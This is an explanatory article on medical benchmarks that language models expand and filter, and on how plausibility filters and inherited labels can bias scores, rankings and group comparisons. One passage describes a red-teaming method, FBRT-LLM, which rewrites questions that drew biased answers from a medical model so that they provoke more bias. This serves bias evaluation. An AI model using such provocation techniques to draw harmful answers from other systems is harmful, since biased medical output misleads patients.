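# Medical benchmarks expanded and filtered by language models: how a plausibility filter can bias the result

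## What a synthetic medical benchmark is made of and what its score claims

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how well a language model handles medical problems. Exam boards or clinicians wrote the questions in most familiar benchmarks. Some newer benchmarks start from a few dozen human-written questions. A language model expands these into thousands, and the same model or another one then removes those it rates as implausible.

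*Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) expanded 52 written descriptions of patients, each paired with a disease that clinicians had reviewed, into 11,719 queries. Of these, 10,572 are rewrites by a language model. Each rewrite either passed a check by a language model or restates in the first person one that had passed. The other 1,147 queries are the original descriptions and simpler variants, such as a French translation.

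### From seed to score

The seeds are the original descriptions, which an expert wrote or which came from real people. The generator is the language model that writes new queries from a seed, and each new query is a candidate until the filter keeps or discards it. The filter here is also a language model, together with its prompt and rejection threshold. Rejected candidates form the discard pile, and the acceptance rate is the share of candidates that the filter keeps. Every query also needs a label, the answer that counts as correct. Ten thousand queries are too many to label individually, so a candidate usually gets the label of its seed. The tested model is the one the researchers want to evaluate, and the grader, a person or another model, marks its answers.

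One query from the tropical set takes this path:

1. Seed: a 28-year-old man in Uige province who keeps animals and has fever, a rash, confusion and unusual daytime sleepiness. Label: sleeping sickness.
2. Generator → candidate: an 18-year-old woman in Idjwi with the same symptoms. The label carries over.
3. Filter → benchmark, or → discard pile.
4. Tested model: reads the kept query without its label and names a disease.
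5. Grader: compares that disease with the label and marks the answer right or wrong.
6. Score: the share of right answers.

A candidate is a valid case if it could describe a real patient and its label is right. Ideally, the filter would keep every valid case and nothing else. Atypical cases are valid but have a patient, a place or symptoms unusual for the disease, so they can be hard to distinguish from impossible cases in a written description. For example, a tourist who falls ill at home days after a holiday in the Congo would be an unusual patient for sleeping sickness, but the case is entirely possible. A similar query remained in the tropical set after filtering.

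Other teams divide the work differently. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk medical questions, models write the candidates and people filter them, because raw model output is so often medically implausible. In *MedMT-Bench* (2026), which tests long medical conversations, a verifier agent uses several models to screen the candidates before experts edit them. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) keeps its implausible patients to test whether the model notices them. About 2% of its cases contradict themselves, for instance a child with a condition that effectively occurs only in older adults. This is a sensible test, but such cases don't belong in an estimate of diagnostic accuracy.

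Grading is probably the least troublesome step when the label is a short disease name. Asiedu and colleagues' automatic grader accepts "tapeworm" for "taeniasis/cysticercosis", and they checked a subset of its grades by hand. In a larger test of automatic grading, Nananukul and Kejriwal (*From Small to Large*, 2026) found that an independent expert agreed with 49 of the model's 50 grades.

### Why developers let a model write the questions

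Medical models could be tested on large samples of real patients' records, but hospitals are often reluctant to share them for fear of breaking privacy rules, as Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested on public benchmarks built from medical exams. Even a team with access to records has to prepare them before use. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark built on electronic consultations at Stanford, physicians altered ages, lab values and medication lists by hand so that nobody could trace a case back to a patient.

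Clinicians' time is expensive. Asiedu and colleagues paid experts $500 each for about five hours of work, in which each expert answered 205 questions and rated the data. At that rate, one expert would take about 258 hours to go through the 10,572 model-written queries once, at a cost of about $26,000.

Exam questions also leak into training data because they circulate online, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by asking models to reconstruct the hidden question from the answer choices alone. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. Models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without seeing the choices. Some of the reconstruction is surely inference from distinctive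 choices rather than memory, and for every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. Leakage seems to raise exam scores, but it doesn't seem to account for most of the correct answers.

A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), cites leakage as a reason to generate single-use test cases. *LiveMedBench* (2026) instead keeps collecting new real cases from online medical communities, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun testing models on datasets that it withholds from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If the seeds are public, as the tropical ones are, rewriting them protects less against leakage than either of these methods, because the disease, and often the symptoms, stay the same when the wording and the patient change.

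The remaining reason is coverage. *Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025) explains that tropical and infectious diseases affect 1.7 billion people, yet few datasets exist for testing models on them. Alaa and colleagues note that MedQA, the most popular exam benchmark, specifies no disease, population or demographic group. A generator can supply as many patients from Idjwi as a developer asks for. But if the developer expands a benchmark to include rare patients and then applies a plausibility filter that discards those who look unusual, the filter may undo the expansion.

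### What the score estimates

A model's score on 11,719 particular paragraphs matters mainly as an estimate of its average performance over a target population, the real patients or queries that someone wants to draw a conclusion about.

Write *P* for the target population, *x* for a query and *y* for its correct answer, and let *g*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the tested model answers rightly and 0 if it does not. The quantity of interest is the average of *g* over *P*:

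*A* = E<sub>*P*</sub>[*g*(*x*, *y*)]

The score is the average over the *n* queries in the benchmark:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ *g*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

If the queries are a random draw from *P*, and the labels and grading are right, *S* is an unbiased estimate of *A*. In a filtered synthetic benchmark, the generator draws queries from a different distribution, *Q*, and the filter removes some of them. So *S* estimates E<sub>*Q*</sub>[*g* | kept], the model's average over the generated queries that passed. This can differ from *A* because the generator's case mix (its proportions of diseases, severities and kinds of patient) differs from the real one, because the filter changes that mix again, or because some labels are wrong.

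*ESL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic health records that unfold over time, states that its model-generated distributions do not perfectly mirror real clinical populations. Screening can shift the population even when the cases are real. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) cut about 250,000 published case reports down to 990 cases, partly with a language model's screen that favoured common conditions and atypical presentations of them and excluded reports mainly about rare genetic disorders. That was a reasonable way to choose cases with educational value, but the resulting score has little bearing on patients with rare genetic disorders.

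Adding queries to a filtered benchmark does not make up for the patients its filter always rejects. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant on the fixed set but not on the wider universe, because the wider estimate includes uncertainty from which questions happened to be selected. For a filtered benchmark, though, "similar questions" means questions that this generator would write and this filter would keep. The wider margin of error therefore accounts for chance in selecting those questions, but not for the patients the filter excludes.

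### Level, ranking and difference

A score can support a claim about a level ("right in 80% of cases"), a ranking of models, or a difference between groups of patients. Asiedu and colleagues make all three kinds of claim. Google's general model Gemini Ultra named the right disease 61.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% for MedLM Medium, a specialised health model, and Gemini's accuracy did not differ significantly by race or gender. The two percentages come from the 52 seeds, which were not filtered, and the race and gender comparisons used variants in which the researchers changed only that detail. The filter matters for the results on the expanded sets, such as the finding that, among patients the filter accepted, Gemini did about equally well whether the rewrite changed only the patient's demographics or also the symptoms.

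A filter can undermine one of these claims without affecting another. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 valid candidates, 200 are atypical, and the filter discards all 200.

| Tested model | 800 typical cases | 200 atypical cases | All 1,000 | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 72% | 80% |
| C | 86% | 75% | 83.8% | 86% |

All three scores are too high. A still leads B by ten points because the filter raises both scores equally. But A now ranks above C, which had led only because of its performance on atypical cases.

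A filter can greatly reduce the measured difference between groups while barely changing the overall score. Suppose that 960 of 1,000 patients live where the disease is common, and the tested model is right about 85% of them. The other 40 are travellers, and it is right about 26 of them, or 65%. If the filter discards 20 travellers, including ten the model would have got wrong, its accuracy on the remaining travellers rises to 80%. The overall score rises only from 84.2% to 84.9%, but the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 5, and a reader would conclude that the model is nearly as accurate for travellers as for residents.

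Claims about the absolute level of a score are the most demanding, and they invite bad comparisons even where no filter is involved. Asiedu and colleagues compare their 61.5% on tropical-disease queries, which had no answer choices, with scores of about 90% on US licensing-exam questions, which do. They take the gap as confirmation that tropical diseases are unfamiliar to these models. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the choices from 2,576 exam questions, the mean accuracy of twelve other models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, a drop large enough that the difference in format could account for the whole gap.

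Rankings are more reliable but can also mislead. Alaa and colleagues matched MedQA questions to hospital notes that called for the same medical knowledge. GPT-4 led Llama 3 by 71% to 54% on the exam questions but trailed it by 28% to 48% on the notes. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, which makes the comparison less clear, but someone choosing between the two for that hospital by exam score would still have picked the model that scored lower on its notes.

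### Test data and training data

Much of the research on synthetic medical data concerns training. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 59 biomedical studies by purpose into training, supplementing real data and protecting privacy, with no category for testing. The techniques for generating training data and test data overlap heavily. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to train clinical models, developers showed a language model five existing questions at a time and had it write a new one. But a filter for test data has to be judged by a different standard from a filter for training data.

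In training, a filter is good if it improves the model that learns from the filtered data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) rates filters by the trained model's performance after selection. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) reports that synthetic question-and-answer pairs can substantially improve reading comprehension when developers filter them first. A filter that removed every atypical patient could still count as good by this standard, provided the model improved on average.

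Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* why even a biased filter can help in training. They study a simple linear model that learns from its own synthetic data. The filter has a slightly wrong estimate of the true parameters and accepts a data point only if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. After one round of retraining, part of the model's error is random noise, which shrinks as the synthetic data grow, and the rest depends on the filter's bias and on how good the model was at the start. A model that began with very little real data is so noisy that reducing the noise lowers its total error, even if the filter adds a modest bias. Over many rounds, though, the model drifts towards the filter's estimate, and if the filter is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse.

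That trade-off doesn't help the developer of a benchmark, who has no noisy model to improve. The filter directly biases the reported score, and making the benchmark larger reduces the random error but not the bias. The bias is also harder to detect because the filtered data are themselves the test, whereas a bad training filter eventually leads to a poor result on some independent test.

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) treats synthesizing benchmarks as harder than synthesizing training data, because a benchmark must evaluate models accurately, while training data is meant to improve a model. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) argue that imperfect synthetic data may improve training but "is unacceptable for benchmarking". They had a language model rewrite two reading-comprehension tests and used further model calls to filter out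 bad questions. The results were often valid, and researchers who compared the model's edits to the passages and questions with human edits generally preferred the model's. But the human edits were harder for the tested models, and the models ranked differently on the two versions. The experiment did not involve medicine or a check for plausible patients, but it shows that checking each item for validity is not enough to preserve a ranking.

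The same queries can serve both purposes, which makes the two harder to separate. Asiedu and colleagues put the full set of seeds in Gemini's prompt as worked examples and tested it again on the expanded queries. Accuracy rose significantly, which they interpreted as better performance across demographics, locations and styles of question. Each expanded query was a rewrite of an example in the prompt, with the same disease as its answer. The gain is good evidence that the examples help Gemini with variants of those examples, but much weaker evidence that they help with patients whose cases were not among the seeds.

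## How a small seed set is expanded into thousands of queries

The tropical benchmark is called TRINDS, for tropical and infectious diseases. Its seeds come from an earlier project by an overlapping team. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) listed tropical diseases from sources such as the World Health Organization. For each disease, they noted the general symptoms it shares with others, the symptoms specific to it, the places where it is common, and risk factors such as sleeping without a mosquito net. They combined these details into 52 patient descriptions and wrote 106 questions from them, 52 of which Asiedu and colleagues used as seeds. The seeds are therefore textbook cases about invented patients who live where a doctor would expect the disease.

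### The TRINDS expansion

Every seed follows the same template, so the researchers could make some variants by removing or swapping parts. Sixteen combinations of symptoms, place, risk factors, age and gender gave 468 queries. Replacing the place with San Francisco gave 52, stating a race gave 159, and stating a gender gave another 159. A French-speaking researcher translated the 52 seeds, and a language model wrote the answer options for 153 multiple-choice questions.

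The large sets needed a generator, which worked in these steps:

1. Invent a patient. The model received the name of the disease and wrote a short description from a menu of origin, location, ethnicity, sex, gender, age, sexual orientation, income and disability. It had instructions to choose regions, and towns within them, where the disease is highly prevalent.
2. Rewrite the seed for that patient, keeping the clinical question the same or very similar.
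3. For the semantic set only, change the symptoms. The model wrote a further query about the same patient and disease with "a different set of common symptoms" and possibly a different background.
4. Filter. A language model discarded rewrites whose symptoms did not match the disease or whose patient did not seem plausible.
5. Put each accepted query into the first person, as a member of the public might type it.

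Asiedu and colleagues print one example from each set for sleeping sickness.

| Set | Queries | The sleeping-sickness example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 52 | A man of 28 in Uige who owns domestic animals has fever, severe headaches, irritability, fatigue, aches, a rash, confusion and daytime sleepiness |
| Demographic | 2,635 | A woman of 18 in Idjwi has the same symptoms and also owns animals |
| Semantic | 2,651 | A South African man of 38 who works on a family farm has been ill for three months, with blurred vision, swollen lymph nodes and a slightly stiff neck among his symptoms |
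| Consumer demographic | 2,635 | A young girl in Owando describes fever, headaches, irritability, tiredness, aches, a rash and much more sleep than usual |
| Consumer semantic | 2,651 | A man of 38 falls ill after a holiday in the Democratic Republic of the Congo |

The researchers also made 52 first-person versions of the seeds themselves.

Besides changing the symptoms, the symptom changer added three months of illness, a physical examination and a medical history. It also made the patient a resident of KwaZulu-Natal, where people are unlikely to catch sleeping sickness. Its prompt named the disease and asked for common symptoms. A model given those instructions will mostly produce typical presentations, so many atypical cases were probably missing before the filter was applied.

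The set sizes partly indicate what happened to rejected candidates. The researchers asked for 50 demographic rewrites of each seed, which makes 2,600 for 52 seeds, yet 2,635 remained after filtering. The race and gender sets suggest that 53 seeds were actually used, since 159 is three times 53. Fifty rewrites of 53 seeds would make 2,650, which is within 15 of the size of both large sets, and a 2025 blog post by Asiedu gives exactly 2,650 for the semantic one. Either the filter rejected almost nothing, or the pipeline kept generating until each seed had about 50 accepted rewrites. Asiedu and colleagues do not report how many candidates they discarded, so the acceptance rate is unknown. If the pipeline did replace rejected candidates, every disease would have about the same number of queries regardless of its rejection rate, and the filter would affect only which patients represent each disease.

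### The experts' ratings and the early scores

Seven experts in tropical disease and public health rated the dataset after answering questions from it. They generally gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness, timeliness, range of diseases, and geographic and demographic diversity. They rated its difficulty 3 to 4. They gave low ratings for variety of question styles, and several complained that the wording was repetitive. They also asked for more specific symptoms and for patients who had taken over-the-counter medicines. Some wanted better model-written queries, and one questioned the inclusion of smallpox, which was eradicated decades ago.

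These ratings are better evidence for the seeds than for the expansion. Each expert answered 205 questions, and only the 153 multiple-choice ones drew on the model-written sets. The experts can therefore have seen at most 153 of the 5,286 clinical rewrites, and they rated the data as a whole instead of checking each label. Some of the repetition they disliked must also come from the seeds, which share one template.

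The scores are now mainly of historical interest. The 2025 post already used a newer model, Gemini 1.5, and by November 2026 Google's researchers were testing Gemini 3.8 Flash on medical cases. Asiedu and colleagues report that Gemini Ultra scored 61.5% on the seeds and 68.7% on the first-person versions, while MedLM Medium scored 47.9% and 46.0%. Both models scored 46.0% in French. On 52 seeds, Gemini's gain of seven points amounts to fewer than four questions. The diagnostic prompt printed in the paper opens with two worked examples, one of which is the sleeping-sickness seed with its answer. A model tested with that prompt would already have the solution to that seed and a strong hint for the queries generated from it.

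### Two pipelines without a disease label

Pfohl and colleagues had built a similar pipeline for EquityMedQA, a collection of seven datasets meant to provoke biased answers to medical questions. Language models expanded two of the seven. Neither dataset lists a correct disease for each question. Physicians and health equity experts read the tested model's long answers and judge whether they contain bias.

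One of the two is FBRT-LLM, short for failure-based red teaming with a language model. (Red teaming is the deliberate search for a system's failures.) It began with 121 questions to which Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, had given answers that at least one of three physicians considered biased. The researchers assumed that a model with a biased answer to one question would probably be biased on similar questions too. They had Med-PaLM 2 write 120 candidates for every seed, 14,520 in all, and for each candidate they drew one of six instructions at random:

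- Write a clinically related question whose answer is likely to differ between demographic groups.
- Add clinical detail so that the answer is likely to differ between groups, especially marginalised ones.
- Change the clinical details so that the question needs deeper medical knowledge.
- Change the details and write as a patient who follows health trends and believes medical misinformation.
- Change the details and the structure so that a naive answer would be entirely wrong.
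- Ask about a similar problem with different symptoms or a different condition.

The last instruction applied only to seeds about a specific condition. After filtering the questions and removing duplicates, the researchers had 3,558 left, from which they drew 661 for human rating.

Even without labels, these candidates are expected to draw bad answers from the model, as their seeds were. This expectation held less well after the rewriting, since raters generally found bias less often in answers to the model-written questions than in answers to questions written by people. Generated questions can stay on topic and still be less likely to draw the bad answers that made the seeds worth expanding.

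The other dataset, CC-LLM (for counterfactual context), is meant for comparing a model's answers to two questions that differ only in the patient. The researchers started from 20 templates. Med-PaLM 2 sampled demographic descriptions using a prompt very like the TRINDS one, except that the prompt allowed countries from around the world instead of places where a disease is common. The model then wrote 815 versions of the templates for those patients. After filtering, the researchers kept five versions of each template, or 100 questions. Five questions form ten pairs, so the 20 templates yield 200 pairs.

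One pair of questions asks how likely a patient with heart failure is to be a candidate for a transplant. The patient is Middle Eastern in one question and a mixed-race, elderly, non-binary person in the other. Age affects eligibility for a transplant, so the right answers may well differ, and a difference between the model's answers would not by itself show bias. Pfohl and colleagues therefore had raters decide whether the ideal answers to each pair should differ before judging the actual ones. The raters often disagreed. On a hand-written set with the same design, agreement about whether the ideal answers should differ was 0.47 among physicians and 0.26 among equity experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If experts who see both questions disagree this much, a pipeline that copies the answer from one patient to another relies on a substantial medical assumption.

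### When an inherited label becomes wrong

TRINDS makes that assumption for every rewrite. How safe it is depends on what the generator changed.

| Operation | What changes | The seed's label stays right if |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the wording | Voice, style or language | No fact that decides the answer is lost or added |
| Changing the patient | Age, sex, place or background | The answer is the same for the new patient |
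| Changing the symptoms | Complaints and findings | The new symptoms still favour the old disease over all others |
| Changing the disease | The condition itself | Never: the query needs a new label |

The TRINDS demographic set changes the patient, while the semantic set changes both the patient and the symptoms. The consumer version of the semantic set also changes the wording.

For questions about diagnosis, a little probability shows where the danger lies. Let *d* be a disease, *s* the symptoms and *c* the patient's circumstances, such as age and place. The best label is the disease with the highest probability given *s* and *c*. If a disease produces roughly the same symptoms in everyone, then

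P(*d* | *s*, *c*) ∝ P(*s* | *d*) × P(*d* | *c*)

P(*s* | *d*) measures how well the symptoms fit the disease, and P(*d* | *c*) measures how common the disease is among such patients. Suppose the symptoms fit disease A ten times as well as disease B. If A and B are equally common, A is ten times as likely as B. If the generator changes the patient's location to a city where B is a thousand times as common as A, B becomes a hundred times as likely as A, even though the symptoms are the same.

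The instruction to choose places with high prevalence is therefore sensible because it protects the labels, but it does so by keeping patients typical, which works against the purpose of a demographic expansion. Asiedu and colleagues made the opposite choice in the San Francisco variants. They moved each patient there and kept the label, and Gemini's accuracy generally fell. They treat the fall as a weakness in models that rely on location without considering travel. But for someone who lives in San Francisco, has a fever and a rash, and mentions no travel, another disease may be the better answer. Pfohl and colleagues give a change of location as an example of an edit that can change the most likely diagnosis. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from reasonable answers that the grader marked wrong.

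Changing a patient's details is more likely to change the correct answer in other kinds of question than in diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gives an example from an exam question about the blood thinner heparin, where the correct loading dose for a 50 kg patient is 1,500 units. A model changed the weight to 100 kg, which raised the correct dose to 3,000 units. In another question, about a bowel disease, a model changed a 24-year-old man to a 24-year-old woman, and the correct answer stayed the same. An automatic judge rated the weight change 4 out of 5 for plausibility and the change of sex 5 out of 5. Both new patients are plausible, so a filter for plausible patients would keep both questions, even though the original answer to the heparin question is now wrong.

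A generator that changes the symptoms can list ones that are all common in sleeping sickness and still describe something that looks more like malaria. One of Asiedu and colleagues' own variants comes close to this. It drops the specific symptoms and keeps the general ones, the place, the personal details and the risk factors. For the sleeping-sickness seed, that leaves a man in Uige with fever, headaches, irritability, fatigue and aches, which would suit malaria at least as well. Gemini scored 61.5% on the full descriptions and 44.5% on this variant, and part of the drop may come from labels that the text no longer supports. Some full descriptions may also be ambiguous, since both models and human experts often mistook hepatitis E for hepatitis A.

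Doctors use similar edits when they want to change a diagnosis deliberately. For *MamaBench* (2026), a benchmark on maternal and child health, three specialists wrote pairs of cases in which the smallest possible edit leads to a different diagnosis. They substituted a symptom, raised the severity, modified a risk factor, shifted the timing or added another illness. The TRINDS symptom changer was allowed to change patients' symptoms and background but had to preserve the diagnosis. Checking whether it did requires medical judgment about each query.

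Rewriting a query in the patient's voice can remove facts. The girl in Owando no longer mentions the confusion that was in the seed, and a confused patient would probably struggle to describe her own confusion clearly. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests whether models give in to patients' mistaken beliefs, also puts published cases into the patient's own words. Its developers excluded patients who were under 12, unconscious, dead or otherwise unable to speak for themselves, which removed 16.2% of the cases from MedQA and 5.0% from a second source. TRINDS has exactly as many consumer queries as clinical ones, so its developers apparently discarded none after the change of voice.

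*Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CV-MedBench, for which a language model deliberately made clear exam questions vague by leaving out essential details, using broader terms or adding mild contradictions. Human checkers agreed more than 95% of the time that the results were fluent, ambiguous and still on the same topic. But a question can stay on topic without keeping the same answer. If the missing detail separated one option from another, the original label is only one of several defensible answers, which partly explains a model's lower accuracy on the vague version.

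Changing the disease in a case clearly invalidates the old label, and the new one is difficult to get right. Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam case that would turn a chosen wrong option into the right one. Only 228 of 900 attempts counted as valid, although the best model, MedGemma 27B, managed 63.3%. Two of the six tested models, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma, judged whether the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked their verdicts. Most of the tested models were also small or old by late 2026, so the overall figure is a poor guide to what current generators can do. It does show that producing a plausible edit is easier than producing one with a known effect on the answer.

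### Newer ways of handling the answer

Several pipelines from 2025 and 2026 avoid copying labels blindly, in quite different ways.

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) starts from 1,001 real admission notes for intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The researchers change one variable at a time: age, gender, ethnicity or one of six vital signs, such as heart rate. For most variables, they draw five values from each of several ranges, from very low to very high. This produces 166,731 variants, about 167 per note. A language model helped to extract the vital signs from the notes, with an error rate of about 5%, and the researchers corrected the errors by hand. They confirmed with a file-comparison program that each edit changed only the intended variable.

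DeVisE tests whether predictions change in the expected direction, because the real patients' known outcomes, such as death in hospital, can't serve as right answers for the variants. If a heart rate rises from 89 to 120, the predicted risk of death and length of stay should rise too. An expected direction is a weaker claim than a label and usually a safer one, but it still rests on medical assumptions. For example, a very sick patient may have a short stay because the patient dies. Changing one variable alone can also produce impossible patients. The lowest range for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, runs from 1 to 70. The diastolic number stays the same, so some variants may have a systolic pressure below the diastolic one.

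*Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes CondMedQA, a benchmark that makes explicit how a patient's condition changes the answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote each question from two Wikipedia articles and recorded two answers, one for the patient described and one for a patient without the special condition. For example, the usual scan for suspected appendicitis is CT, but for a child it is ultrasound. A rule-based filter then removed candidates whose two answers were identical, and team members reviewed the rest. The finished set has 100 questions.

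Three annotators with medical expertise independently checked 30 of the questions. All three agreed about 29 questions when judging whether the answer depended on the condition, but about only 20 when judging whether the recorded answer was correct. One published example, from a set of only 100 questions, contains an error even though people had reviewed it. The question is which antidepressant is contraindicated in patients with bulimia, and the recorded answer is bupropion with the condition and sertraline without it. But without the condition, the question becomes which antidepressant is contraindicated in general, and sertraline is not a correct answer to that.

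People can also repair model-written queries. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, they remove the hopeless ones and rewrite the weak ones to improve their medical basis. This takes more work per query and is harder to scale.

When a pipeline changes only the wording of a case, it can check the facts one by one. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice, the voice of a patient under financial strain, and a voice shaped by family and tradition. A second model, which could not see the retelling instructions, checked that every original fact was still there, and the first model tried again when one was missing. Three physicians then examined 300 of the retellings and found no omitted or altered facts in any of their 900 ratings.

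This is a much stricter test than asking whether a patient seems plausible, but it catches missing facts more readily than new ones. Retellings in the two patient voices are more than twice as long as those in the clinical voice, and 79% to 94% of the patient-voice retellings add at least one clinically relevant detail, depending on which model does the counting. These details include home remedies and exposures, which can matter to a diagnosis. Only about half of the patient-voice retellings state the age as a number, although many others give it in words or indirectly. Models were less accurate on the patient voices, but the drop in accuracy did not grow with the amount of added detail, which suggests that the additions changed few labels.

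*MedDialBench* (2026) keeps the medical facts and the correct diagnosis fixed and varies how a simulated patient behaves in conversation. Combining 85 cases, 17 patterns of behaviour and five tested models produces 7,225 dialogues. To make sure that a conversation could reveal the diagnosis, the developers kept only cases that at least one of the five models had solved in an ordinary consultation, which reduced the set from 107 cases to 85. They say the excluded cases needed a physical examination or a scan, but the rule would also remove a fair case that was too hard for all five models.

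The largest recent pipeline, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), uses no inherited labels. It started from 436 articles in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. A model broke each article into possible diagnoses, tests, complications and branching treatment plans, then wrote two to four cases for every item or branch. The researchers asked for atypical and borderline presentations as well as standard ones. Each case had its own grading criteria, drawn from the same article. The answer can therefore change when the patient changes, whereas TRINDS keeps one answer for a whole family of rewrites.

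A verifying model compared each case with the article and had it regenerated up to five times if the two disagreed. The US articles yielded 32,621 verified cases, from which the researchers sampled 3,200 for the main benchmark, 800 for each of four stages of care. Specialist clinicians did not write or check the cases individually, and the researchers acknowledge some ambiguous settings and occasional errors in the extracted treatment plans. A case with an atypical presentation will probably pass if the article describes that presentation, but the verifier may reject a valid case that the article leaves out.

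## What "plausible" means and what the filter asks

Bergamaschi and colleagues' verifier checked each case against a reference article. The filters for TRINDS and EquityMedQA relied only on a prompt and what the model had learned about medicine. What such a filter removes depends on how the model interprets "plausible", which can refer to at least six different properties.

### Six properties in one word

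| Property | A sleeping-sickness query that lacks it |
|---|---|
| The text is coherent | The patient has never had a fever and has had one for a week |
| Such a patient could exist | A girl of four drives a lorry for a living |
| The symptoms fit the label | The only complaint is a swollen ankle after a fall |
| The disease occurs in that place and group | The patient has never left San Francisco |
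| The case is common | A tourist catches the disease on safari |
| The question has one best answer | A man in Uige has fever, headaches and fatigue, which suit malaria just as well |

A valid case needs five of these, but it doesn't have to be common. A filter that requires cases to be common will discard atypical ones. Because people travel, the test for place is whether the patient could have been exposed to the disease. Someone who lives in San Francisco can have sleeping sickness after a trip to Zambia.

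### What the prompts ask

The published prompts are short. In each dataset, a candidate has to pass two questions.

| Dataset | Questions put to the filter | Property tested |
|---|---|---|
| TRINDS | "Does the demographic in the QUESTION plausibly exist?" | The patient could exist |
| | Do the symptoms "match" the named disease? | The symptoms fit the label |
| CC-LLM (EquityMedQA) | The same demographic question as in TRINDS | The patient could exist |
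| | Do two versions ask about the same condition? | None of the six: it compares two rewrites |
| FBRT-LLM (EquityMedQA) | Is the question "non-contradictory"? | The text is coherent |
| | Is it about health or health policy? | None of the six: it checks the topic |

The health question for FBRT-LLM is very permissive. A statement, a story prompt or even a joke passes if it is about health. Pfohl and colleagues then did a light manual review to remove obvious errors.

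None of these prompts tells the model to check whether the disease occurs where the patient lives, or whether another disease would be a better answer. This matters more for TRINDS than for EquityMedQA, which has no disease labels. The demographic prompt that Asiedu and colleagues print does not name the disease, and their other prompt covers only symptoms, so only the generator determines whether the disease fits the location. A reader who learns only that a language model removed the implausible queries could easily assume that it had checked both the location and the alternative diagnoses.

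The symptom question also leaves out how common the disease is among such patients. It covers only P(*s* | *d*), the fit between symptoms and disease. If a set of symptoms fits three diseases equally well, a filter that works correctly will answer yes for all three.

Pfohl and colleagues took the model's single most probable answer to each question. In effect, the filter keeps a candidate whenever the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", whether the probability of "yes" is 51% or 99%. A developer worried about losing atypical cases could discard only candidates for which "no" had a probability above, say, 90%, but more bad candidates would then get through.

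### Two patients with sleeping sickness

Sleeping sickness is a good test case for these questions because its geography is well mapped. Tsetse flies spread the parasite, which has two forms: gambiense in western and central Africa, and rhodesiense in eastern and southern Africa. According to the World Health Organization's page *Human African Trypanosomiasis*, rhodesiense invades the brain, which marks the second stage of the disease, within a few weeks and kills within six months. Gambiense progresses over about three years, though this varies a great deal.

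The TRINDS farm worker from KwaZulu-Natal, in eastern South Africa, has been ill for three months, which is possible with either form of sleeping sickness. He complains of fever but has none when the doctor examines him. These findings are compatible because *Symptoms of Sleeping Sickness*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists fevers that come and go.

The problem is where he lives. *Human African trypanosomiasis cases diagnosed in non-endemic countries (2011–2020)* (Franco, Cecchi and colleagues, 2022) counts South Africa among the countries where people do not catch the disease locally. Doctors there diagnosed 11 of the 49 cases found in such countries over the decade, more than in any other. But all 11 patients, who included hunters, tourists and conservation workers, had probably caught it in Zambia, Malawi, Uganda or Tanzania.

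This is an understandable mistake for a model to make. Tsetse flies do live in north-eastern KwaZulu-Natal, where they feed on cattle and carry animal parasites, according to *A distribution model for Glossina brevipalpis and Glossina austeni*. An older WHO fact sheet notes that many regions have the flies but not the human disease.

The query mentions no travel, so a local doctor would have better explanations than sleeping sickness, such as tuberculous meningitis, for months of headaches, blurred vision and a slightly stiff neck. The correct answer to both filter questions is still yes, because 38-year-old South African farm workers exist and the symptoms match sleeping sickness. The filter could therefore have worked perfectly and still kept a query with a doubtful label.

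The other patient is a man who went on holiday to the Democratic Republic of the Congo three weeks ago and came home three days ago with a fever, rash, headache and neck pain. Today he is extremely sleepy. In his case, the country fits human African trypanosomiasis. *The elimination of human African trypanosomiasis* (Franco, Priotto and colleagues, 2024) lists 16,677 cases there between 2013 and 2022, far more than in any other country.

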